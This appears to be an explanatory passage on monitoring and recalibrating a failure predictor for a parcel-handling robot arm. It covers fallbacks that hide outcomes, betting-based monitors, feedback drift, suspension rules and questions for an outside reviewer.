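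The estimator can judge a robot's run after it ends, which makes its job easier. For example, an image of a parcel on the floor is better evidence than any image from before the drop. An engineer can also have people check a random sample of runs and use the results to correct the estimate. Suppose the estimator puts the error rate at 0.5% over 10,000 runs, but finds only 3 errors in a sample of 500 where people find 7. The engineer adds the difference of 0.8 percentage points and gets 1.3%. The correction is uncertain with so few errors, but it doesn't depend on the estimator being right.

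### The outcomes that a fallback hides

When an alarm stops the arm, nobody sees whether it would have dropped the parcel, so the share of failures the predictor misses can't be calculated from the records alone. Suppose 10,000 runs include 300 alarms and 10 drops without an alarm. If 190 of the alarms were correct, the predictor missed 10 of 200 failures, or 5%. If only 10 were correct, it missed 10 of 20, or 50%.

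The engineer can still fully observe the share of all runs that fail without an alarm. For a policy that fails in 2% of runs and a predictor that misses 5% of failures, this share should be at most 0.1%. She can test that limit by betting against it, multiplying her money by 10 after each drop without an alarm and by 0.991 after every other run. With the new wrapping, such drops occur in 1.1% of runs, and she would typically get a warning within about 180 runs. This test measures harm more directly than the miss rate does, but it can't show whether the failure rate or the miss rate has changed, because twice as many familiar failures would also double the drops without an alarm.

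To measure the miss rate itself, she has to find out what would have happened after at least some of the alarms.

| Method | What it costs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the run with the fallback off | Another run, and possibly a crash | The scene has changed, or the policy acts partly at random |
| Replaying the run in simulation | A detailed log and a good simulator | The simulator leaves out the cause of the failure |
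| Silent operation, where the predictor records alarms but triggers nothing | Every failure happens for real | A supervisor steps in and hides the outcome again |

Farid and colleagues used the first method in their flight room, where they could put the obstacles back and knew that the policy would act the same way again. In a depot, the original conditions may be harder to restore because a parcel has shifted or a person has walked past. If the policy acts partly at random, the run must be repeated several times, since one success doesn't show that the interrupted run would have succeeded.

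Simulation avoids the damage, but its errors can be dangerous. If the log doesn't record that a wrapping is slippery, the simulated gripper will hold the parcel and the engineer will count a correct alarm as false. After enough of these mistakes, she may relax the threshold and cause real drops. She can first check the simulator by replaying runs that had no alarms, since she knows how those ended. If it doesn't reproduce the drops in those runs, she has little reason to trust its results for the alarms.

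Silent operation gives the best data but no protection, so it suits a trial period with empty boxes, low speeds and nobody nearby. A less risky version lets a random tenth of alarms continue under supervision. If 30 of the 300 alarms continue and 19 end in a drop, she estimates that 190 of the 300 were correct, which, with 10 missed drops, puts the miss rate at 5%. With only 30 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share of correct alarms runs from 44% to 80%, so the miss rate could be anywhere from 4% to 7% even if the 10 missed drops are typical. The runs that continue have to be chosen at random, because if the supervisor lets only safe-looking runs continue, most of them will succeed and the alarms will seem less accurate than they are. When a continued run could injure someone, she should keep the fallback on and accept that she won't learn whether the alarm was correct.

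### How the safety layer changes its own data

When a fallback works, the failures it prevents are not recorded as failures. In the example with 200 failures, 190 end as safe stops and only the 10 missed ones appear as drops. If the engineer retrains the predictor on the recorded drops, it learns from 10 unusual cases and may get worse at predicting the common ones. Recalibrating on those drops causes a similar problem. They all have safety scores above the old threshold, so raising it enough to catch them will cause many more alarms. Each extra alarm triggers the fallback, which prevents her from seeing what would have happened without it. If she repeats the process, the system drifts towards a constant alarm. The same happens with an adaptive threshold that receives only the misses.

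A stop can also change where the next run starts, since the arm may leave a parcel half lifted. If the engineer calibrated with the fallback switched off, her calibration data include no runs that start from such a position.

Workers adapt as well. Suppose that the 200 failures include 150 bags, of which the predictor misses 2, and 50 boxes, of which it misses 8. The workers get tired of alarms for bags and start moving the bags by hand. The arm now fails only 50 times, and the predictor misses 8 of those failures. The miss rate is now 16%, above the 5% limit, even though missed drops have fallen from 10 to 8. Harm can also increase while the miss rate stays the same. If the alarm has worked well for months, workers may trust it enough to give the arm heavier parcels or stand closer to it.

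Policy updates are easier to handle because they happen at a known time. Cao and colleagues allow updates only between runs. In their arm experiment, they used the recorded runs to correct the policy's actions, and the share of unsafe runs fell from 46% to under 1%. The corrected policy counts as a new one, so the old predictor's guarantee doesn't cover it.

### When to suspend, recalibrate or withdraw

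Levy and Perl propose that an authority publicly state the acceptable failure probability and the range of permitted inputs before any test. A later test against the same two limits either confirms or invalidates the certificate. The operator of a failure predictor can likewise write down, before deployment, which events suspend the guarantee.

| Event | Immediate action | What restores the guarantee |
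|---|---|---|
| A new policy version, camera or gripper | Suspend it, without waiting for a warning | Calibration runs with the new version |
| The monitor gives a warning | Suspend it and look for the cause | Calibration runs from after the change |
| A failure of a kind missing from the calibration data | Suspend it for those situations | Labelled runs that include them |
| A sharp rise or fall in alarms | Check a random sample of outcomes | A sample consistent with the limit |
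| Outcome records or random checks stop | Suspend it until they resume | A new check of recent runs |
| No threshold meets both error limits, or conditions keep changing faster than failures accumulate | Withdraw it | A better predictor, or a narrower range of uses |

When the operator suspends a guarantee, she also has to slow the robot down, restrict it to familiar parcels or have a person watch it, since the suspension alone doesn't protect anyone. She should decide on these measures in advance, because the pressure to keep working will be strongest on the day of the warning.

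To recalibrate, she should collect new runs rather than rely on the ones that led to the warning, since a warning tends to come after an unusually bad streak. She needs as many new failures as for a first calibration. The monitor then restarts with $1, and its allowance for false warnings has to cover the restarts too. She could halve the allowance each time, an option Cao and colleagues mention for successive runs. With a total of 5%, the first monitor could have 2.5% and warn at $40, and the next could have 1.25% and warn at $80.

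### Questions for an outside reviewer

A reviewer can check most of the evidence without access to the policy's weights. She needs the run logs, the version history and permission to conduct a few tests.

1. Which error does the guarantee limit, at what rate and confidence, and for which version of the policy and which places? A single sentence should answer all of this.
2. Can she recompute the threshold from the raw calibration runs, and does she get the same labels when she watches a random sample of them?
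3. How many calibration failures are there of each known kind, and which kinds have occurred since that the data don't contain?
4. For what share of recent alarms does anyone know the true outcome, and who or what chose those cases?
5. Did the operator fix the monitor's bets before seeing the data, and does the limit on false warnings cover every run, site and restart?
6. If the miss rate doubled tomorrow, how many weeks would pass before a warning, and how many people or goods would be at risk in that time?
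7. Does the monitor respond to a deliberate fault, such as worn gripper pads on a test robot with empty boxes?
8. Who can suspend the guarantee, what does the robot do differently within the next hour, and when did the operator last practise this?
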